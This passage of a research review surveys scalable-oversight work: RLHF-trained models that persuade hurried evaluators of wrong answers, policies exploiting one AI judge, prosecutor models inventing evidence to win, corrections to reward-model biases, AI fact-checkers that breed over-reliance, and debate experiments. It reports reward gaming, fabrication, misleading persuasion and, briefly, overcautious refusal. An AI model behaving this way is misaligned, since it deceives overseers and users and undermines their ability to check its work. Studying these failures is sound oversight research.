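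Chandna and colleagues respond that either explanation makes the original result look fragile, because a modest change of model or prompt was enough to remove it. That is a reasonable argument about falling accuracy but a weaker one about compounding, because wrong answers can become more persuasive without accuracy falling. In the original study, too, the evaluators' verdicts changed strikingly while correctness hardly moved. If a policy keeps guessing but argues better for its guesses, its accuracy stays at 50% but its false positive rate can still rise.

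### Later tests with AI judges

No later study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a corrected training setup. Several related experiments have used AI models as judges.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the same reading dataset but gave the full story to the model that argued. In the consultancy condition, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the model quoted. Training against this judge raised how often the judge sided with the model from 36% to 50%, while the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend.

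If the judge's accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, these figures imply that its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 18% before training to 32% afterwards. Its acceptance of correct answers rose by the same amount, from 54% to 68%. The judge therefore seems to have become more lenient overall, unlike the human evaluators. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge was unusually sceptical of the starting model because the judge had learned from arguments by people and by a stronger model.

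The trained model's methods were also partly specific to its judge. Its success rates with this judge and with a different one, GPT-4o, correlated at only 0.51 across training, so a model can learn to exploit one judge without becoming equally persuasive to others. By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge became less accurate as they selected more persuasive one-sided arguments. However, Arnesen and colleagues note that this judge was too inclined to agree, siding with the strongest arguers more than 90% of the time.

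Training a model to be more persuasive can also make its errors easier to detect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded them for convincing an AI juror. When the juror was initially sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The researchers then showed individual fabrications to fixed versions of the prosecutor model, together with the real evidence, and asked whether each was true. Fabrications from later in training were easier to identify. The prosecutor had become more persuasive by inventing more evidence, though each piece was less plausible. The test involved no people, and judging one claim against a list of evidence is easier than judging a whole argument under time pressure.

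Another experiment, in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that training can increase both ratings and misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, well above the share before training. In simulated marketplace conversations, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading. The experiment did not measure whether evaluators became worse at noticing errors, so it is evidence about what training rewards rather than about compounding.

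### How much of each result survives

In the reading task, the human measurements are still valid, because the faults were in how the model was trained. People did accept more of the trained model's wrong answers. The experiment shows that a small model became better at defending wrong answers to hurried people when it usually lacked the information to answer and was trained on rewards that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. Some real systems may resemble this setup, such as a model that answers questions about documents its overseer never opens. But the result is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the model and the overseer usually have the material they need.

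The evidence from the programming experiment is stronger. The training reward was based on running the programs, so it contained real, if limited, information about correctness, and most problem descriptions were complete. The truncated inputs and the output limit could have made the programs harder to read, but they do not obviously explain why wrong programs became so good at passing evaluators' tests, which the reward encouraged. In the forum version of their post, Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems accounted for most of the effect. The result still comes from a single training run, judged by ten people, with a shortcut that the researchers had built into the reward. Repeating the experiment with complete problem descriptions, a higher output limit and a reward model trained on evaluators' actual verdicts would test whether ordinary ratings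 can produce the same effect.

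## Removing one cue from the reward

If raters reward a surface cue too much, developers can correct the reward rather than the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by retraining reward models on counterfactual pairs, and Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty for agreement. Other methods change the score directly, without new ratings. But developers have to identify the cue first, and removing it can push the policy towards a different cue.

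### Penalties and subtraction

The simplest correction is a length penalty,

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λn/100,

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and λ is the penalty per 100 tokens.

A developer can instead estimate how much length contributes to the score and subtract that amount. The developer takes answers that the reward model has already scored and fits a linear model that predicts the score from length and any other measured cues. If the original score is r and the slope for length is g, the corrected score is r − g × length. Huang and colleagues published a version that fits a curve to length alone, since an extra 100 words may affect the score more in a short answer than in a long one.

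The estimate can mislead if it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose length doesn't affect a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, but scores tend to be higher on prompts that call for long answers. Across all prompts, the score might rise by 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting that increase would penalize the longer of two answers to the same prompt, although the original scores had no length bias there.

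Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they retested Huang and colleagues' method. They had five reward models each pick the best of 64 answers to general requests. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones each model chooses between, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and its direction reversed for three of the models. On maths problems, the accuracy of one model's selections fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other models' accuracy changed little.

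In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared such corrections on RM-Bench, the test with a better and a worse answer in different styles. They also tested their own method, which finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the prompt. It then holds these neurons, under 2% of the total, at their median values. The table shows how often a reward model called FsfairX ranked the better answer first.

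| Correction | Better answer has the richer style | Same style | Worse answer has the richer style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracted length curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons held at their medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the curve replaced a preference for rich style with a preference for plain style, and this change did not show in the overall accuracy. The penalty reduced the original preference without reversing it. Holding the neurons at their medians also avoided a reversal, but it barely changed this model's preference for style.

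Shinoda and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on preferences labelled by another reward model, with and without the length penalty. With the penalty, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. So whether the penalty helped depends on how much of the AI judge's preference for longer answers was justified.

### Editing the reward model from inside

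Fein and colleagues tried to remove a cue from a reward model's internal activations. They began with pairs of inputs that differed mainly in the cue, such as "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". For each input they recorded the activations in the last layer before the score. The difference between the two groups' averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents the cue. When the reward model reads a new answer with activations h, the edit replaces them with

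h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α = 1 removes everything along that direction. If the final layer computes the score as w · h + b, the edit lowers the score by α(p · h)(w · p). It is therefore another form of subtraction, based on the model's internal representation of the cue instead of a word count.

The researchers applied this edit to the five reward models from their maths test. When the cue was length, the edit narrowed the gap between concise and padded correct answers, both in the older DeBERTa model, which favoured padding, and in newer models that penalised it. It also worked for DeBERTa on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, where the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. But one of the newer models that had penalised length in the maths test already favoured longer answers on RewardBench2. The edit slightly strengthened that preference, raising the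 correlation from 0.27 to 0.31.

Before the edit, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. The edit reduced this penalty for hedging. Afterwards, the models scored direct wording higher on questions they could answer correctly and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong, which is roughly what a developer would want.

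Removing the confidence cue entirely can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues attached a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence for correct answers. The full edit raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. A half-strength edit left the second model's correlation unchanged.

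The edit also reduced a preference for answers in certain positions in three of the five models, but it could not reduce sycophancy without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. To measure sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a hint, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models favoured the wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one are evidently too similar inside the model for one direction to separate them.

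Fein and colleagues also classed reward models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as a bias too complex for a linear edit. The correlation between an answer's reward and how typical the answer was of a given language model averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.4 in individual cases.

The length, position and uncertainty edits combined had little effect on general accuracy, lowering the average on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the five reward models chose among 64 answers to a prompt, the length edit improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of them, but the fifth won only 46% of comparisons with its unedited version.

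### Choosing which cues to edit

Liu and colleagues introduced BiasReducer, a method that selects which cues to edit for each new dataset. It covers seven cues, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, and changes only the weights of the final scoring layer. For each cue, it finds the direction in which the model's activations vary with the cue, then shrinks the weights along that direction. It sets the strength of each edit to change scores as much as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. Given new answers, it ranks the cues by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies up to four edits, without using data on which of these answers people preferred.

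Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the part of RM-Bench where the worse answer has the richer style. It also rose from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, another test of superficial biases, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Chatbot Arena comparisons where voters rejected the longer, more formatted answer.

The Arena test is a poor way to tell whether the edit went too far. In each of its 1,000 pairs, the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much formatting, so a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The RM-Bench figure has the same weakness, since subtracting the length curve did very well on that part of the test by reversing the bias. The limit on lost accuracy gives BiasReducer some protection against reversing the bias.

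Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward model to train two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen's answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 after training on the original reward, and Llama's averaged 291, compared with 318. An AI judge found less sycophancy in both policies. It rated the quality of Qwen's answers higher than with the original reward (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and that of Llama's about the same. Liu and colleagues did not report the policies' factual accuracy or how confident they sounded.

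### How a length penalty can favour a wrong answer

Suppose a reward model scores a correct, hedged 300-token answer at 5 and a wrong, confident 100-token answer at 4. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens lowers these scores to 2 and 3, so the wrong answer ranks higher. Any penalty above half a point per 100 tokens would have the same effect.

If these were the only two answers and the policy initially gave each half the time, training at pressure 1 would raise the correct answer's share to 73% without the penalty but lower it to 27% with the penalty. Although the penalty doesn't measure confidence, it promotes the confident answer because that answer is short.

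Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of outcome "reward bias substitution", in which correcting for one cue shifts optimisation pressure onto another. To test for it, they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward came from one of the Skywork models in Fein and colleagues' study, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each penalty setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run.

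They then asked each policy 1,000 open trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had it state the probability that its answer was right. An AI judge compared the answers with the correct ones. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
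| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. The policy's confidence also became less useful for predicting which answers were right. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU stayed about the same, so someone who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

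Without the penalty, stated confidence stayed at its starting level. This suggests that RLHF does not always make models more confident. It could still do so in other models, because the training here was short and Meta had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions. A stated probability also differs from the assertive tone that Hosking and colleagues studied.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that the policies began optimizing for confidence instead. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points with no penalty to 43 points with the strongest one. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether the change happened because the reward model scores confident answers higher, and they did not measure how often the policies declined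 to answer. Accuracy under the strongest penalty is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the study used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Removing a cue from the reward may not always shift optimization pressure to the same behavior. The policies showed no clear trend in how often they abandoned correct answers under pushback. In an earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, policies trained with a similar length penalty became overcautious and refused too much.

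No one has tested whether people find the penalised policy's errors harder to catch. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that raters could accept a larger share of wrong answers if a correction made those answers sound more confident.

### Why a fixed set of answers cannot certify a repair

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. But training produces new answers, which depend on the starting model as well as the reward. Two developers could use the same corrected reward model to train different starting models and get opposite results, so the test score alone cannot predict the outcome.

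The covariance theorem from the discussion of sycophancy shows what the test leaves out. If a correction subtracts g times the length from the reward, then under weak pressure k it changes the average of any other feature f by about

−k g Cov(f, length).

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers. The correction lowers accuracy if those answers tend to be more accurate when they are longer, and raises confidence if they tend to be more confident when they are shorter. These correlations may be quite different in a fixed set of answers from other models.

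Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models. The reward is the sum of length, a second surface cue and true quality, and the correction removes length. All three features follow normal distributions with variance 1, so the formula is exact at any pressure, with g = 1.

| Correlation of length with the second cue | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second cue | Change in quality | Outcome |
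|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | none | +0.5k | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5k | +0.5k | Better quality, but another cue shifts |
| 0.5 | slightly above 0 | −0.5k | slight fall | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | none | −0.5k | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical in all four cases, so no test on those answers can distinguish the cases, even if it includes each answer's true quality. Adding more answers or cues does not help as long as the answers are fixed in advance.

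The paper defines substitution broadly enough to cover any shift in a second cue when quality fails to improve, including the weakening in this construction. If the second cue's correlation with length were −0.5 instead, the cue would become stronger by 0.5k, which is closer to what "substitution" suggests.

The proof shows that such tests can't guarantee a good outcome, but they may still help predict one. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. The proof also has an exception when the test answers come from the starting model, because a developer can then reweight them by e^(kr) to estimate what training will do. This works poorly when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, because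 the sample will contain few of them.

### What to measure instead

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward in best-of-N selection or a short training run, then examining the resulting answers. Developers should compare these with answers produced under the uncorrected reward and report the change in quality along with changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with two or more unrelated starting models.

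Researchers should also report how widely the scores are spread before and after the correction. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the optimization pressure, so a test that only compares rankings would miss the change.

If quality falls, the researchers suggest trying weaker versions of the correction. If one of these beats the uncorrected reward, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed real information about quality.

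The paper proves that these measurements are enough to tell success, substitution and overcorrection apart. This is nearly true by definition, since the paper defines these outcomes by changes in quality and in the other cues. Such a test also can't rule out substitution by cues it doesn't measure.

A trustworthy measure of quality is harder to obtain. TriviaQA has known answers, so the loss of accuracy was easy to see. For tasks without known answers, the measure of quality may be another rating, and a judge who prefers short, confident answers could rate a harmful correction as an improvement.

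Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias and found that none reported enough to certify success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests, including one of Fein and colleagues' method. Another twelve reported better policies but did not adequately track other cues. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in a trained policy's answers.

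The corrections may still have worked where measurements are missing. In one of the twelve more favourable works, Shen and colleagues trained a separate small model to absorb the effect of length and discarded it before training the policy. Human judges preferred the policy's answers 57% of the time, counting ties as half, even though they were shorter. The study tracked no other cues, so it is unclear whether the answers also sounded more confident.

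## Giving raters evidence instead of an AI verdict

Developers can try to make answers easier for raters to check instead of correcting the reward afterwards. An AI model could supply the sources a rater needs or just a verdict on whether the answer is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared these two kinds of help and several mixtures of them. Raters did best with sources alone, but the advantage disappeared in a later round with more practised raters.

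"Amplified oversight" is Google DeepMind's term for using AI to help people judge AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes it the first step in the company's plan for training models that do not pursue unintended goals.

### How the fact-checker works

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

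The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on demonstrations by people, so that it checks a sentence in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, with links to their sources.
4. Explain what the quotations imply for each claim, and rate the claim.
5. Rate the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

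The checker runs 50 times on each sentence. A program discards badly formatted outputs, which leaves about 33 on average. The most common rating among the remaining outputs becomes the AI's rating, and its confidence is the share of those outputs that gave that rating. For example, if 24 of 32 outputs rate a sentence accurate, the AI's rating is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.75.

Ratings with higher confidence were more often correct. But this kind of confidence measures consistency, so a mistake that a checker makes on every run will also get high confidence.

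### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The AI's ratings were correct for 87.7% of the sentences. Crowdworkers without AI help could search the web themselves, and their individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the crowdworkers who rated each sentence, between five and six on average, was correct 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for this vote.)

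People could still improve on the AI, because its accuracy fell sharply when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority vote 71.3%. Using the vote for those sentences and the AI's rating for the rest gives an overall accuracy of

87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences. A threshold fixed in advance might have produced a smaller gain.

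This kind of routing also leaves many of the AI's errors unreviewed. The figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, and that about 125 of them were on sentences no person would check because the AI's confidence was above the threshold. Even if raters had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

### Nine forms of help

In a second round, Jain and colleagues tested whether the checker's output could help people rate the sentences the checker was unsure about. One group of raters worked without help, and nine other groups each saw a different version of the output. Eight versions contained a selection of the search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. The ninth showed two outputs arguing for opposite ratings. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one group.

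On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Accuracy was 68.7% when raters saw search results without the quotations and 64.9% when they saw the two opposing outputs.

The averages hide a large difference between sentences that the AI rated correctly and sentences that it got wrong.

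| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong | Error correlation with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.10 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 0.17 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 0.44 |

The 45% and the error correlations are calculations from the paper's other figures. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts were right 69.8% of the time overall, slightly more often than raters without help. But far more of their mistakes were ones the AI also made, so they were less useful for catching its errors.

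Verdicts caused significant over-reliance when they came with reasoning or a confidence score, meaning that raters did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong than they would have without help. The confidence score did not prevent this, even though it was 0.62 or lower for all of these sentences. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on them, but not significantly, so the study does not show that a bare verdict is safe.

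Lack of effort does not fully explain the over-reliance. In another test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, even with the bonus.

The benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm from verdicts with reasoning. The p-value for the benefit was 0.023, and the researchers made nine such comparisons. If no form of help had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low.

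### Why a verdict can mislead

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* found a similar pattern in an older experiment. Crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group read ten Wikipedia passages per claim, and another read a ChatGPT explanation that included a verdict. The two groups were almost equally accurate overall, at 73% and 74%. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the passages and 49% for people who had no help.

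People did work faster with the explanations, spending about one minute per claim compared with two and a half with the passages. Many said they found the explanations convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

To check a fact, a rater has to find a source, read it and compare it with the claim. Quotations spare the rater most of the searching, but the rater still has to make the comparison. An AI verdict lets the rater skip all three steps, so it becomes a new surface cue. The verdicts were right on only 60.5% of the low-confidence sentences.

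Quotations made each fact easier to check, but in Jain and colleagues' study every form of help, including quotations, increased the time raters spent per sentence. The researchers suggest that raters who saw quotations may have opened the linked pages more often. The quotations may therefore have led raters to check more thoroughly, although the study did not test this directly.

Quotations also have an advantage over confident wording because the model under evaluation does not write them. The checker's quotations came word for word from web pages, but an AI selected them, and Jain and colleagues warned raters that the evidence could be untrustworthy or irrelevant.

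Whether a verdict helps on average depends on how often the AI is right. Let q be the share of its ratings that are correct. With the accuracies from the table, adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations improves average accuracy only if

86q + 45(1 − q) > 79.3q + 64(1 − q),

which means that q must exceed about 0.74. But once q exceeds about 0.76, the AI's rating alone is more accurate than a rater who sees its reasoning and verdict. If raters responded in the same way at every level of AI accuracy, there would be almost no range in which showing them verdicts was the best choice. Below that range, raters with quotations would do better, and above it the developer could use the AI's rating directly.

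### Why the benefit disappeared with practice

In a third round, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, it had risen from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters. The checker's full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

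The researchers attribute the improvement in unassisted accuracy to practice, including work on other teams' fact-checking tasks. However, they compared whole rounds and did not follow individual raters, so some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters dropping out.

Practice may also explain much of the two-point gain in the study's best result. When the researchers sent the 280 sentences to raters with quotations and took a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which they compared with the 89.3% from unassisted raters in the first round. But the run with quotations was open to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters probably had more experience. In the third round, the same routing gave 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with quotations.

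### When the verdict comes before the evidence

Sources may help less if people have already seen the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

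GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly and the participants 74%. A second group, which also received AI-written suggestions for what to research, scored 73%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants treated support for any of the answer's claims as support for its conclusion.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer and also scored 73% on average, with individual scores from 50% to 90%. This group was small and separate from the randomised experiment, so its results can't establish that people should do their research first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people over-relied on AI less when they had to make their own decision before seeing its advice.

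In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no significant rise in over-reliance when they added explanations to an AI's verdicts. The 208 participants could open two source documents on the same screen and chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Participants used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

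This does not contradict Jain and colleagues' finding that verdicts mislead, because every participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw a verdict. The explanations did reduce how much people looked at the sources. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those with one.

Evidence can also contain surface cues. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. A misleading passage with plenty of numbers might therefore persuade raters more than an accurate one without any.

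### AI-written critiques

A critique points out possible faults in an answer. It combines evidence with a verdict, directing the rater to a particular passage and labeling something there as wrong.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early system that OpenAI built to criticise ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and rated critiques of it, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those ratings. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

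Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing CriticGPT's false alarms.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers, most of them not code, that a rater had marked as flawless in ChatGPT's training data. When it claimed to find a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Selection could explain some of this difference, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem. McAleese and colleagues caution that AI critics may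 remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports an experiment with maths questions from China's university entrance exam. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, answered 46.1% correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached 53.1% accuracy, and people who instead critiqued the model's own critiques reached 56.3%, about 3 points higher.

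### Comparing answers claim by claim

Another approach changes how raters read the answers. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to split two answers into short statements, each with one piece of information. The interface links similar statements across the two answers and fades statements that seem less relevant to the question. Raters can still read the original text.

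In a test with 160 people, raters chose the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with this interface and 61.6% with an ordinary side-by-side view. Among participants who were not fully certain, the gain was 6.4 points. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average.

However, the "correct" answer was the one that earlier crowdworkers had preferred in the HH-RLHF dataset. The result shows that people agreed more often with those crowdworkers, but it does not establish that they caught more factual errors. If the crowdworkers had favored answers with some surface cue, an interface that helped people reproduce their choices would also score well.

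The researchers also left out pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, to limit any bias towards longer answers, so the experiment can't show whether reading claim by claim reduces that bias. Splitting the text might make tone and layout less influential, but the fading could introduce a new cue, because an AI model decides which statements look important. Shi and colleagues say the method is poorly suited to judging an answer's tone, style or coherence.

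### From better ratings to a better model

Jain and colleagues tested individual factual sentences, most of which a rater could check against published sources. Their results may not apply to personal advice, long arguments or questions about events with little public documentation. A rater who checks single sentences can also miss an important omission or a false conclusion drawn from true statements.

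The study reports overall accuracy, which counts both rejected true sentences and accepted false ones as errors. It does not report how each form of help changed the false positive rate.

None of these studies trained a policy on the improved ratings. McAleese and colleagues considered such a comparison ideal but too expensive, and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. That assumption could fail if the policy adapts to the new way of rating. If raters check quotations, for example, the policy might learn to make fewer false claims, or to make vague ones that no quotation clearly contradicts.

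## Hearing two opposing AI arguments

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Each model has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, which a rater reading a single answer would have to find alone. Two recent experiments found that debate helped people judge factual claims. A third trained a model through debate, but its judge was an AI.

### Why an opponent might help

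Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents answer a question and exchange statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

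Debate could also weaken some surface cues. Two copies of the same model write about equally well and sound about equally sure, so fluency and confidence no longer favour one answer. But the judge still has to recognise which objections are sound. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win some debates.

### Consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary feedback

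Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opposing argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

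Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50%, but would score 90% with a model that was right 90% of the time.

The researchers therefore also let the AI choose which answer to defend. With no opponent, AI judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. With an opponent, the judges agreed with the AI less often. Their accuracy fell slightly when the AI was right and rose substantially when it was wrong, so debate lowered the false positive rate but also led them to reject some correct answers.

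An opponent has to be good at finding flaws to be useful. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged questions about a text they could not read in full. When the debaters were people, judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. With AI debaters of that time, there was no clear difference between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). Judges rated the AI debaters worse than human debaters at engaging with their opponent's arguments.

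### COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject where people already hold strong beliefs. They selected 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. From 650 survey respondents they recruited 68 judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

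Each judge rated a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then went through three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters before rating the claim again. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Judges could question the models but could not open the sources, whereas raters in Jain and colleagues' study received quotations and links. There were 448 sessions with a consultant and 448 with debaters.

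| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's lead in final accuracy was about 15 points among mainstream judges and about 5 points among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. In the conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the overall lead is 4–10% across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

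The mainstream judges lost accuracy under consultancy because wrong consultants talked many of them out of correct answers. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge started with the correct answer and met a consultant who argued against it. The judge kept the correct answer in only 39.5% of these sessions.

The session counts also show that judges ended up agreeing with 63% of the consultants who were wrong and 84% of those who were right. In the debates, the wrong side won 30% of the time and the right side 70%. Debate therefore made judges about half as likely to accept a wrong position, but also less likely to accept a correct one.

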